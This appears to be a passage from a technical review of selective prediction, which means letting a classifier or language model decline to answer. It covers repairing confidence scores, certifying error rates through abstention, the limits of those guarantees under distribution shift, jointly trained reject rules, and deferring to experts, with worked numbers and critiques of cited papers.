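If the aim is to filter answers, it makes more sense to tune the score for filtering than for calibration. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, did this for 84 ready-trained ImageNet classifiers. Their best method subtracts the average logit μ from each logit, divides by a measure of the logits' overall size, and takes the largest result as the confidence score:

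$$\max_j \frac{z_j-\mu}{\left(\sum_k |z_k-\mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

They choose the exponent p that gives the lowest AURC on labeled images. The division doesn't change which option scores highest, so the classifier gives the same answers. But the divisor differs from image to image, so the ranking of those answers by confidence can change. With p = 4, the dog photo gets a score of 1.00 and the cat photo 0.88.

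The largest improvement was for the classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL. With its usual confidence score, no threshold could get the error rate below 5%. With the new score, it could answer 55.3% of questions with an error rate of 2%. Its normalized AURC, which is 0 when confidence ranks the answers perfectly and 1 when the ranking is random, fell from 0.44 to 0.17. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single constant, reached only 0.35 when done in the ordinary way, but 0.20 when the temperature was chosen to minimize AURC.

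Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. For the others, such as the older network VGG16, the usual score was already about as good as any Cattelan and Silva could compute from the logits. They found that the broken scores were more likely to be underconfident than overconfident, and that fixing how the scores ranked predictions didn't reliably improve calibration. The fix needed fewer than 500 labeled images.

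The new score also outperformed the usual one on corrupted images, although the researchers had tuned it only on clean ones. In one test, moderate corruption reduced a classifier's accuracy from 80.8% to 58.9%. The classifier could regain 80.8% accuracy on the images it answered by answering only 52.3% of all images with the usual score, or 58.6% with the new one. A score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed it to answer 72.9%.

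This kind of repair normalizes confidence against the logits of the other options, so it can't be applied to a language model's stated confidence, which is a single number.

### Ties and groups

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it often merges them. On the ten scored answers from the first section, it gives the top six a score of 0.83, the next three 0.67 and the last one 0. The wrong answer that used to rank first is now tied with five right ones. Merging scores can only remove possible thresholds, so the error floor can't fall. Here it stays at 16.7%. AURC improves from 0.351 to 0.192 because picking at random among the tied six is better than starting with the wrong one. If the original order is good, merging makes AURC worse.

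Histogram binning also creates ties, and it can reorder answers by chance. With five equal bins, the answer scored 0.50 is alone in its bin and is correct. Its new score is therefore 1, which puts it ahead of every other answer on the evidence of one answer. Rabanser's thesis listed a form of binning among the ways to improve the order. In a later paper, Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for filters, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which it consistently lowered AUROC.

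A calibrator can reorder answers usefully if it uses information beyond the score. In the history and chemistry example from the previous section, every answer had the same calibrated score of 0.85, so ordinary calibration had nothing to correct. A calibrator that also uses the subject would assign 0.95 to the history answers and 0.75 to the chemistry answers. At 50% coverage, the error rate would fall from 15% to 5%.

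Calibration within many groups at once is called multicalibration. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a result by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) that links it to error prediction. Roughly, another predictor can forecast a model's errors better than the model's own confidence does only if that confidence is miscalibrated for some group of inputs. The groups can be defined by the question, the model's internal features or the answer. In Hu's test, for example, Llama flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, so about 52% of its flags were right, compared with about 66% of its decisions not to flag. A single temperature treats both decisions alike. A separate adjustment for each might improve the ranking of answers by confidence, but every extra group needs its own labeled examples.

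### When rescaling is enough

Rescaling is enough when a model's confidence scores already rank its answers well and only the scale is wrong. A developer can check the ranking by sorting some labeled answers by score and measuring the error rate at the coverage they want. Suppose a moderation team wants to automate half of its decisions, with at most 10% of those wrong. In Hu's test, Gemma and both Qwen models meet that target, and temperature scaling then makes their confidence figures usable. The filter itself doesn't need rescaling if the team sets its threshold by counting errors on labeled items.

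Mistral, OLMo and Llama miss the target at every temperature. The target requires a full accuracy of only 45%, and even Llama gets about 54% of the items right. The models make enough correct decisions, but their confidence scores don't separate correct decisions from wrong ones well enough.

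## Can an error rate be guaranteed, and does the guarantee survive new kinds of questions?

A threshold chosen by counting errors on labeled answers depends partly on luck. If a filter accepts 100 labeled answers and all of them are right, the true error rate could still be close to 3%. Certification methods add a margin for chance, so that a developer can state with, say, 95% confidence that at most 1% of the answers a system gives are wrong. These methods work with any model and any confidence score. But if the score is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, the system may have to refuse nearly every question, and the guarantee holds only for questions like the labeled ones.

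### Certifying a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm for image classifiers that also works for language models. It relies on a bound for a single threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts n labeled answers and k of them are wrong. The bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have only a small probability δ:

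$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With no errors, the left side is (1−b)ⁿ, and 0.99ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 299. So certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 accepted answers without an error, provided the developer fixed the threshold beforehand.

Most developers would rather search for the threshold that lets the system answer the most questions. The algorithm sorts the labeled answers by score and computes the bound for a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept more answers. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. With 1,000 labeled answers, this takes ten steps. Each step is another chance for the bound to be wrong by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by ten. The table shows how many accepted answers each case requires at 95% confidence.

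| Case | At most 1% wrong | At most 5% wrong | At most 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed beforehand, no errors | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| Threshold fixed beforehand, one error | 473 | 93 | 46 |
| Search over ten thresholds, no errors | 528 | 104 | 51 |

Withheld answers don't count toward these numbers, so a system that answers 20% of questions needs about 1,500 labeled questions to get 299 accepted answers. Its true error rate also needs to be well below the target. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 299 right answers in a row, so it would usually fail to get a 1% certificate from a sample of that size.

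The error bounds in the paper seem lower than its own formula gives. On CIFAR-10, about 31 of roughly 3,900 accepted images were wrong. At the stated confidence of 99.9%, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. The error rate on separate test images was 0.92%, so the classifier met its 1% target there, but the labeled images were too few to certify that target.

The search also assumes that a stricter threshold lowers the error rate, but this can be false when the model makes confident errors. The bound for the final threshold is still valid, but it may be above the target. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this assumption by testing each threshold separately. For each one, the method calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the target. A threshold passes if that probability is small enough.

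Their method can also search without dividing δ. The developer fixes an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and stops at the first failure. To certify a bad threshold, the procedure would have to pass the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, one confident error can end the search early. Suppose the target is 1% and the first threshold accepts 299 answers, one of them wrong. The test fails and the search stops, even if the next 174 answers are all correct and a threshold accepting all 473 would have passed.

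### Conformal abstention

For language models, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used a simpler rule called conformal risk control. It picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where α is the target and n counts all labeled questions, including those the system declines. With 99 labeled questions, a 5% target allows four wrong answers and a 1% target allows none.

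That is far fewer labels than 299 accepted answers, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the labeled sets a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. It also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, whereas selective risk is their share of answered questions, so a system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% target.

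The difference shows up in the paper's own results. The researchers tested Gemini Pro on puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, with a 10% target and 3,200 labeled questions. One confidence score was the number of extra samples, out of ten, that the model judged to match its main answer. With this score, the system declined 11% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly, so about 7% of its given answers were wrong. With the log-probability of the answer as the score, it declined 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. This met the target, yet about 10.8% of the given answers were wrong. (An automatic grader decided which answers were wrong, and the researchers allow for a true error rate up to 5 percentage points higher.)

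Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, directly estimate the share of given answers that are right. The developer chooses what share of questions the model should answer, and the method sets the threshold to match. It then multiplies the model's accuracy on the labeled questions by the share of right answers that pass the threshold, and divides by the share of all answers that pass, with small corrections for sample size.

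The formula's result is close to the plain accuracy of the accepted labeled answers, with little allowance for luck. Suppose a model gets 50 of 99 labeled questions right, and the threshold accepts 20 answers, all of them right. The formula then guarantees that at least 94% of given answers will be right. For the same 20 answers, the bound in Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper is only 86% at 95% confidence. One reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues treat the accuracy measured on the labeled set as the exact true accuracy, so their guarantee is better read as an estimate.

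The paper's larger contribution is probably its confidence score. A small separate model computes the score from how the language model's internal representations change from layer to layer. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, the score had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 on six datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a standard score based on token probabilities. The small model needed training on labeled answers, which here came from the same datasets as the test questions.

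Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how often an error rate could be certified across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate. The study used six open models and targets from 5% to 20%. The most successful method certified 80 combinations (11%), and none of these exceeded its target on the test questions. At a 10% target, nearly all the certificates were for putting data into a fixed format, where the models' average error was only 3.3%.

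Kotte also states the a/c limit from earlier as a minimum rate of abstention. A model that would be wrong on a share μ of all questions can meet target α only by declining at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% target requires declining at least 78% of questions.

### What an average can hide

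A certificate for selective risk places no minimum on coverage. A system that answers one question in a thousand can have a valid certificate if the developer has labeled enough questions. Conformal risk control is even easier to satisfy, since a system that never answers meets every target. A developer should therefore set a minimum for coverage too. Checking coverage requires no labels, because the score alone decides which questions the system answers.

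The certified error rate is also an average over all users and topics. Suppose a system receives 900 common questions and 100 about rare diseases.

| | Common questions | Rare diseases | All given answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 90 of 900 wrong (10%) | 30 of 100 wrong (30%) | 12% wrong |
| Strict threshold | 5 of 500 wrong (1%) | 10 of 20 wrong (50%) | 2.9% wrong |

The strict threshold makes the system look four times safer, but a larger share of its answers about rare diseases are wrong. This happens when many of a group's errors have high scores, so the filter removes a larger share of the group's right answers than of its wrong ones. Fewer people with rare diseases get a wrong answer (10 instead of 30), but anyone who gets an answer has less reason to trust it.

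The developer can certify each group separately if there are enough labels. With 20 groups and a 1% target, the developer needs 597 accepted answers per group, or 11,940 in total, all correct, to be 95% confident that all 20 certificates hold. The developer also has to know which groups matter, because a certificate for medicine as a whole would still hide the problem with rare diseases.

### When the questions change

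All these guarantees assume that the labeled and future questions come from the same source. In the earlier example, the error rate was 5% for history and 25% for chemistry, or 15% for an equal mix. If 80% of the new questions are about chemistry, the error rate rises to 21%, even though the model and its scores haven't changed.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested a change of this kind with real data. They used labeled questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, then tested on 4,212 questions about news articles from NewsQA. The system had to answer at least 60% of the questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. For Llama-3-8B, a simple baseline with no guarantee under such a change almost always reported that both targets were met, but 27.8% of the answers it let through were wrong.

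The researchers then used the correct NewsQA answers to estimate the best result any threshold on their score could achieve. At a 10% error rate, Llama could answer only 5.0% of the questions, and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash could answer 20.9%. Even with 20% of its answers wrong, DeepSeek could answer only 52.5%. Their certification method, which used no NewsQA labels, did not certify a threshold in any of the 2,000 trials. This was correct, since no threshold came close to the targets.

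Kotte's tests also transferred thresholds from one dataset to another, such as from trivia to search queries, and error exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. These transfers were hard, because the models' average error on the new datasets was 40% to 84% before any abstention. By Kotte's formula, even with a perfect confidence score, the models would have had to decline between a third and four-fifths of the questions to meet the target. The tests show that an old threshold can fail badly, but they are weaker evidence about milder changes in the questions.

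### Repairing the guarantee

When new kinds of questions appear, a developer can retrain the model, or leave it unchanged and refit the threshold, reweight the old labels or screen out unfamiliar questions.

Refitting the threshold on newly labeled questions is the most dependable way to restore the guarantee, because the labels come from the questions the system now faces. This takes as many labels as the original guarantee did, or more if the system has to decline more questions. But on NewsQA, even a perfectly refitted threshold would have met the 10% error target only by answering far fewer than the required 60% of questions.

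The threshold can also adjust as feedback arrives. Kotte tried this on data split in its original order, as a stand-in for gradual change. A fixed threshold exceeded the target in 15 of 25 cases, and the adjusting one in one. However, the update rule as printed works backwards. It lowers the threshold after an error, which lets more answers through, and raises it after an abstention. If the experiment used the rule in that form, the threshold could have risen until the system refused nearly everything, which would also explain the drop in violations. On the 16 transfers between datasets, the adjusting threshold exceeded the target as often as the fixed one. A different monitor exceeded the target on none of them, but it requires a record of whether each answer would have been right, even for questions the system declined, which few deployments could provide.

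Reweighting reuses the old labeled answers, weighted to match the new mix of subjects. If chemistry goes from 50% of questions to 80%, each labeled chemistry answer gets a weight of 1.6 and each history answer 0.4, and the estimated error rate rises from 15% to 21%. Measuring the new mix requires only unlabeled questions. The estimate is correct if the error rate within each subject stays the same, but too low if the new chemistry questions are also harder.

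The weights are rarely known for real changes, and estimating them takes a lot of data. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method given the exact weights certified thresholds in 583, while Liu and colleagues' method, which estimates the weights, did so in eight. Neither method violated its targets. In one setting, reliable certification took about 16,000 examples with known weights and about a million with estimated ones, though the two methods also differ in other ways. The paper also proves that a developer who knows only an upper limit on the weights can't get a certificate that works for every possible change, no matter how much data is available.

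A screen for unfamiliar questions is meant to flag them before the model's answer reaches the user. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested one on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They set it to reject at most 5% of familiar images, and it flagged more than 99% of unfamiliar images, which came from ImageNet. The guarantee covers only the 5% limit, not the share of unfamiliar images flagged. News articles and Wikipedia passages are probably much harder to tell apart than these two image sets, and a news service couldn't use a screen that rejected every question about the news.

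A related approach trains a separate model to decide when to answer. Kamath, Jia and Liang did this in 2020 for question answering on unfamiliar topics, according to Liu and colleagues. The separate model may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

Of these remedies, only retraining can produce more right answers. Rabanser and Papernot recommend training methods designed to withstand changes in the data, but they didn't measure how much this would help. Switching to a stronger model can also help, as the rise in coverage on NewsQA from 5.0% to 20.9% suggests. After either change, the old certificate no longer applies because the answers and their scores have changed, so the developer also needs newly labeled answers from the new model.

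## Does training a classifier to reject beat adding the reject rule afterwards?

A developer who retrains a classifier can train its reject rule at the same time, instead of adding a threshold to the finished model. In theory, this can lower the error rate at the same coverage. In tests on image classifiers, though, the learned reject rules often did worse than a plain threshold on the same network's confidence.

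### When confidence is the wrong signal

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) makes the theoretical case for training two functions together, a classifier and a rejector. Its example places points on a line with three zones. The left zone mixes pluses and minuses at random, the middle has only minuses, and the right has only pluses. The classifier can draw just one boundary, with minus on one side and plus on the other, and its confidence in an answer is the point's distance from that boundary.

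Suppose 100 points are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The left zone runs from 0 to 4 and has 20 pluses and 20 minuses, the middle zone runs from 4 to 7, and the right zone runs from 7 to 10. The best boundary, at 7, gets 20 points wrong, all of them pluses in the left zone. But the left zone is farthest from the boundary, so the classifier is most confident there, even though half its predictions in that zone are wrong.

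If the system should answer 60 of the 100 points, a confidence threshold rejects the 40 nearest the classifier's boundary. The classifier had labelled all 40 correctly, so selective risk rises from 20% to 33.3%. A rejector with its own boundary at 4 would reject the left zone instead and leave no errors.

The example depends on the classifier being too simple. Let η(x) be the true chance that a point at x is a plus, and let a rejection cost c and an error cost 1. A classifier that can represent any function can use η(x) − ½ as its score, and Cortes and colleagues show that the best rejector then rejects exactly when

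$$\left|\eta(x)-\tfrac12\right|\le\tfrac12-c$$

This is Chow's rule written as a threshold on the classifier's own score. In the example, η is 0.5 in the left zone, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, so the threshold rejects only the left zone. A large neural network can represent such a function, but training may not find it.

The example also doesn't show that the classifier needs retraining. Its best boundary is at 7 with or without the rejector, so a developer could leave it there and fit the rejector afterwards. Retraining helps when the option to reject changes which classifier is best. Suppose instead that the left zone has 28 pluses and 12 minuses, the middle has 15 minuses and the right has 45 pluses. The best classifier without rejection labels every point a plus and makes 27 errors, one fewer than with the boundary at 7. At 60% coverage, the best rejector for this classifier keeps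 the right zone and 15 points from the left, with an expected error rate of 7.5%. Training the classifier and rejector together would put the boundary back at 7 and reject the left zone, for an error rate of zero.

Cortes and colleagues tested joint training on seven small datasets with two classes each. The baseline also took the cost of rejection into account during training, but it could reject only by confidence. The researchers then adjusted its threshold so that both methods rejected the same share of points. In their table, the joint method's errors appear to be a share of all points, but the adjusted baseline's a share of accepted points. Among accepted points, the joint method's error rate was 3.2% against the baseline's 13.5% on the skin dataset, and 2.2% against 4.4% on banknotes. The joint method did better on six of the seven datasets, but some of the figures can't be right.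 On one dataset, rejecting about 4% more points supposedly raises the baseline's error rate from 9% to 35%.

Joint training can also cover systems that pass rejected questions to experts, as in Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*.

### Three ways to train a network to reject

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, brought joint training to deep networks. Their network has a shared body and three outputs. One output classifies the image, and another gives a selection score g between 0 and 1. The third is an auxiliary classifier, which the network uses only during training. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

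$$\alpha\left[\frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i}+\lambda\max(0,\;c-\bar g)^2\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\bar\ell_{\text{aux}}$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss on an image. The fraction is the average loss weighted by g, so the network can lower it by giving difficult images a low score. The next term penalizes an average score below the target coverage c, since otherwise the network could reject almost everything. The last term trains the auxiliary classifier on every image. Without it, the network would focus on some images before learning useful features, and could settle on the wrong images.

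The developer chooses a target coverage before training and must train a new network for each target. The actual coverage can still differ from the target. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 70% coverage answered 77.3% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this with a threshold on g, which they set using unlabeled images.

SelectiveNet compares its method to a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions and so studies just the five easiest topics. But its results give little support for training toward a specific coverage, the share of images the network answers. A network trained for 90% coverage got 0.79% of its answers wrong when set to answer 80% of images. The network trained for 80% coverage did no better, with 0.86% wrong.

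Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, instead add one extra class that stands for abstaining. They treat classification as a bet in which the network divides its money among the classes and can hold some back. The loss for an image is

$$-\log\left(p_y+\frac{p_r}{o}\right)$$

where p_y is the probability given to the correct class, p_r is the share held back and o is the payoff for a winning bet. If the network puts 0.05 on the correct class and holds back 0.90, the loss at o = 2 is 0.69. Without the extra term, it would be 3.0. A lower payoff makes holding back more attractive. The developer can choose any coverage afterwards with a threshold on p_r, so one network is enough.

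The extra class may add little to a good probability estimate. If the top class has a true probability p of being right, the best share to hold back at o = 2 is 2(1 − p), up to a maximum of 1, which gives 20% at p = 0.9 and 80% at p = 0.6. Ranking images by this share therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p, except that all images with p below 0.5 are tied. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that one can calculate the ideal rejection score from the class probabilities without training. They argue that their loss helps mainly because the network learns better internal features.

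*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also uses an extra class, but gradually stops insisting on labels that the network can't learn. Its loss is

$$-\left[t\log p_y+(1-t)\log p_r\right]$$

The weight t on the label starts at 1, and any weight not on the label goes to abstaining. After each pass through the training images, t moves 1% of the way toward the probability the network gives the label. If that probability stays at 0.2, t falls to 0.49 after 100 passes and 0.24 after 300. The developer again sets coverage with a threshold on p_r.

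The table shows published error rates on CIFAR-10 for networks with the same basic design. The first column of results is for an ordinary network that rejects an input when its softmax confidence, the probability of its top class, is low.

| Coverage | Ordinary network | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
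| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

All three methods beat the ordinary network at 95% and 90% coverage, but Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training already made fewer errors at full coverage. At 90% coverage, each system rejects 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. These rejections caught about 419 errors for the ordinary network, 415 for Deep Gamblers and 431 for self-adaptive training, so almost all of the two methods' improvement came from more accurate classification. Better rejection contributed more at 95% coverage, where Deep Gamblers caught 280 errors and self-adaptive training 285, compared with 247 for the ordinary network.

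The same calculation isn't possible for SelectiveNet. Its 6.79% at full coverage appears to be the ordinary network's result, since Geifman and El-Yaniv give the same figure for every method they compare.

### Keeping the network and replacing the reject rule

Joint training changes both the classifier and the reject rule, so a lower error rate could come from either. Feng and colleagues separated the two in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. They kept the jointly trained networks but ranked the answers by softmax confidence instead of the learned rejection scores. This lowered the error rate, and they concluded that the earlier gains came from a classifier that generalized better, not from the learned reject rule.

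Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, repeated this swap on three image datasets. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each have 100 categories, and Stanford Cars contains photos of different car models. The table gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong for each ranking method.

| Network and dataset | Learned score, 70% coverage | Softmax, 70% coverage | Learned score, 30% coverage | Softmax, 30% coverage |
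|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet, CIFAR-100 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| SelectiveNet, ImageNet-100 | 8.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| SelectiveNet, Stanford Cars | 23.7% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Deep Gamblers, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Deep Gamblers, ImageNet-100 | 18.9% | 9.6% | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Deep Gamblers, Stanford Cars | 26.2% | 23.0% | 18.7% | 10.6% |

Softmax confidence was much better than the learned scores in most cases and never clearly worse. For SelectiveNet on Stanford Cars, the two performed about equally well. On ImageNet-100, using the learned score of Deep Gamblers to reject 70% of the images only reduced the error rate from 20.8% to 18.8%. This may be partly due to poor training settings, because the same kind of score worked well in the original CIFAR-10 tests.

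Mishra and colleagues give a plausible reason for SelectiveNet's weak scores. A large network can get nearly all of its training images right, including kinds it would get wrong in a test, so the selection score has few errors to learn from. One way to avoid this is to train the classifier on half of the labeled data and use the other half to learn where it makes mistakes. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two methods that do this, but warns that the classifier may get worse when data is scarce.

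The swap shows that the learned score is often unnecessary, but it doesn't by itself show that joint training improved the classifier. In one of Mishra and colleagues' tables, the ordinary network has an error rate of 22.3% on CIFAR-100 at full coverage, and the two jointly trained networks, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, both have 21.7%. In another table, SelectiveNet has 22.1% and Deep Gamblers 22.4%, so the improvement may be no larger than the variation between training runs. On ImageNet-100, the gain was 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

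Mishra and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary network that rejects by softmax confidence at the same coverages. Geifman and El-Yaniv do, but they didn't try softmax confidence on SelectiveNet. A developer considering joint training should test both rankings on both networks. If the ordinary network with softmax confidence does as well as the others, there is no reason to retrain.

Mishra and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a learned score can beat softmax confidence. Their method, SYNC, adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss that pulls the selection score toward the softmax confidence:

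$$\mu\left(g-(\max_j p_j)^{\gamma}\right)^2$$

On ImageNet-100 at 50% coverage, 3.3% of the answers accepted by the new score were wrong, compared with 5.6% for the same network's softmax confidence and 4.5% for SelectiveNet. The new score had the lowest error rate of all the methods at every coverage from 30% to 90%. This is possible because the score uses the network's internal features, not just the top probability.

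The advantage didn't carry over to the other datasets. On Stanford Cars, the new score and softmax confidence were about equal. On CIFAR-100, with γ = 1, as on ImageNet-100, the new score's error rate at 60% coverage was 8.9%, against 6.0% for softmax confidence. A different γ made the new score much better on CIFAR-100, so γ needs tuning for each dataset.

### Ordinary training can damage the reject rule

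Training choices made for other reasons can affect how well a reject rule added later works. Label smoothing often improves accuracy, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues it made the classifier's confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Xia and colleagues explain this through the effect of label smoothing on the logits. With K classes and smoothing strength s, the target for the correct class drops from 1 to 1 − s + s/K, and the target for every other class rises from 0 to s/K. If the network's top answer is right, smoothing therefore pushes its logit down by an extra s − s/K in each training step (before multiplying by the step size). If the answer is wrong, smoothing pushes the logit up by s/K. For an answer with probability q of being right, the average extra downward push is

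$$q\left(s-\frac{s}{K}\right)-(1-q)\frac{s}{K}=s\left(q-\frac1K\right)$$

With 100 classes and s = 0.1, the push is 0.094 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and 0.049 for one with a 50% chance. Smoothing thus reduces confidence most for the answers most likely to be right, which narrows the confidence gap between right and wrong answers.

In theory, label smoothing could preserve the ranking of answers by confidence. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would give its top class a probability of (1 − s)q + s/K, where q is the true probability of that class, s is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. This value still rises with q. But real networks fit a limited set of training images, often with almost no errors, so they can learn to give nearly the same confidence to every answer.

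Repairing the damage doesn't always require retraining. Xia and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by normalizing the logits after training, the same kind of repair that Cattelan and Silva used. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* also criticizes softmax confidence for being sensitive to the scale of the logits, and proposes scores based on the raw logits instead. A jointly trained network should therefore have to beat an ordinary network with a repaired score, not just one that uses its default confidence.

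## When a question can be passed to an expert, must the model be retrained?

Whether it helps to pass a question to an expert, either a person or another model, depends on the expert's error rate as well as the model's. A developer can often build a good deferral rule without changing the model. In theory, retraining has a clear advantage when the model is too small to learn everything, because it can make the model concentrate on what the expert gets wrong. The usual training methods don't reliably achieve this.

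### The best rule for deferring

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a widely used way to train a classifier and a deferral rule together. The goal is to minimize the errors of the whole system plus the cost of using the expert:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-r)\,\mathbf{1}\{h\neq y\}+r\left(\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}+c\right)\right]$$

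Here h is the model's answer, m is the expert's and y is the correct one. The rule sets r to 1 to defer to the expert and 0 to let the model answer, and each bold 1 counts an error. The penalty c for deferring is measured in errors, so at c = 0.1 ten deferrals count as much as one wrong answer.

Suppose the model has a chance p_M of being right on a question and the expert a chance p_E. Keeping the question costs 1 − p_M on average, and deferring it costs 1 − p_E + c. Deferring is therefore cheaper exactly when

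$$p_E-p_M>c$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is optimal for any two fixed models. If the expert is always right, the rule becomes Chow's rule, a threshold on p_M alone. Otherwise, the decision also depends on how likely the expert is to be right, as these three questions show for c = 0.1.

| Question | Model right | Expert right | Gain from deferring | Best decision |
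|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | keep |
| 2 | 75% | 98% | 23 points | defer |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 4 points | keep |

A confidence threshold sends question 1 to the expert first, even though the expert hardly helps with it, and can't send question 2 without sending question 1 as well. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the model's percentages here are already exact.

### When the model's confidence is enough

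Many systems use a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to an expert if its confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and deferrals if ranking questions by the model's chance of being right (p_M) produces the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the expert's (p_M − p_E). An expert who is equally accurate on every question meets this condition, and one who is less accurate on the questions the model finds hard can also meet it, if the expert's accuracy drops less than the model's. For example, if the model is right on 50% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones, and the expert is right on 80% and 95%, deferring gains 30 points on the hard questions and 5 on the easy ones, so it is best to pass on the questions where the model is least confident.

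The paper tests three situations in which the condition fails, all with image classifiers. In the first, a small network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories could defer to a larger specialist network, trained on every dog image but only a few percent of the other images. Whenever the small network was unsure about a photo, the confidence rule sent it to the specialist, even if it didn't show a dog. When the larger network had trained on all the images, the confidence rule worked about as well as the alternatives.

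Noisy labels cause a different problem. The researchers gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100. The small network was unsure about images from those categories, but the larger one had learned nothing useful about them either, so deferring them wasted computation. The third situation is a shift between training and use. Half or three-quarters of the categories had only 50 training images each instead of 500, but all categories were equally common in the test. The larger network performed better on the rare categories than the small one, but the small network's confidence didn't reflect that difference.

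A learned rule can handle all three without changing either model. On held-out labeled images, the developer records +1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right and 0 otherwise. The average of this number for a given kind of image is p_E − p_M, so predicting it and deferring when the prediction exceeds c approximates the optimal rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues used a small network whose only input was the first model's output probabilities. It trained in a few minutes on 5,000 or 10,000 images, while the ImageNet classifiers had taken four to seven hours on more powerful hardware. The paper gives the results only as plots, which show that deferring by the learned rules was more accurate than deferring by confidence over much of the range of deferral rates.

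The learned rules also had limits. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other images, its errors were harder to predict, and one learned rule fitted its own training data well but failed on new images. If nothing in the first model's output indicates where the expert will fail, a learned rule can do no better than a confidence threshold. Using the expert's own confidence isn't a reliable substitute, because the dog specialist could be highly confident about photos without dogs. It would also require running the expert, which takes more compute, on every image.

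### A case where the model has to change

No deferral rule can help if the model and the expert have learned the same things. Suppose 55% of cases belong to group A and 45% to group B, and every case has two possible answers. The model is too small to learn both groups, so it learns one and guesses on the other, where it is right half the time. The expert is always right on A and guesses on B.

| System | Wrong in A | Wrong in B | Wrong overall |
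|---|---|---|---|
| Model that learned A, no deferral | 0% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Model that learned A, best deferral rule | 0% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Model that learned B, no deferral | 50% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Model that learned B, A deferred | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who trains the model to perform well on its own will teach it A, the larger group. Deferral is then useless, because the model and the expert are both perfect on A and both guess on B. Training the model to work with the expert means teaching it B instead. The model is then less accurate on its own, but the combined system makes no errors.

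But that system defers 55% of cases. If the expert has time for only a share d of all cases, the model that learned B must guess on the remaining group A cases, and the overall error rate is (55% − d)/2. The model that learned B therefore beats the model that learned A only if the expert can take more than 10% of cases, and is worse when no expert is available.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, call the first approach staged learning, since the classifier comes first and the deferral rule second. Joint learning chooses both together. The paper bounds the largest possible difference in error between them, Δ, for problems with two labels:

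$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\le\Delta\le\frac{d_R}{d_H}$$

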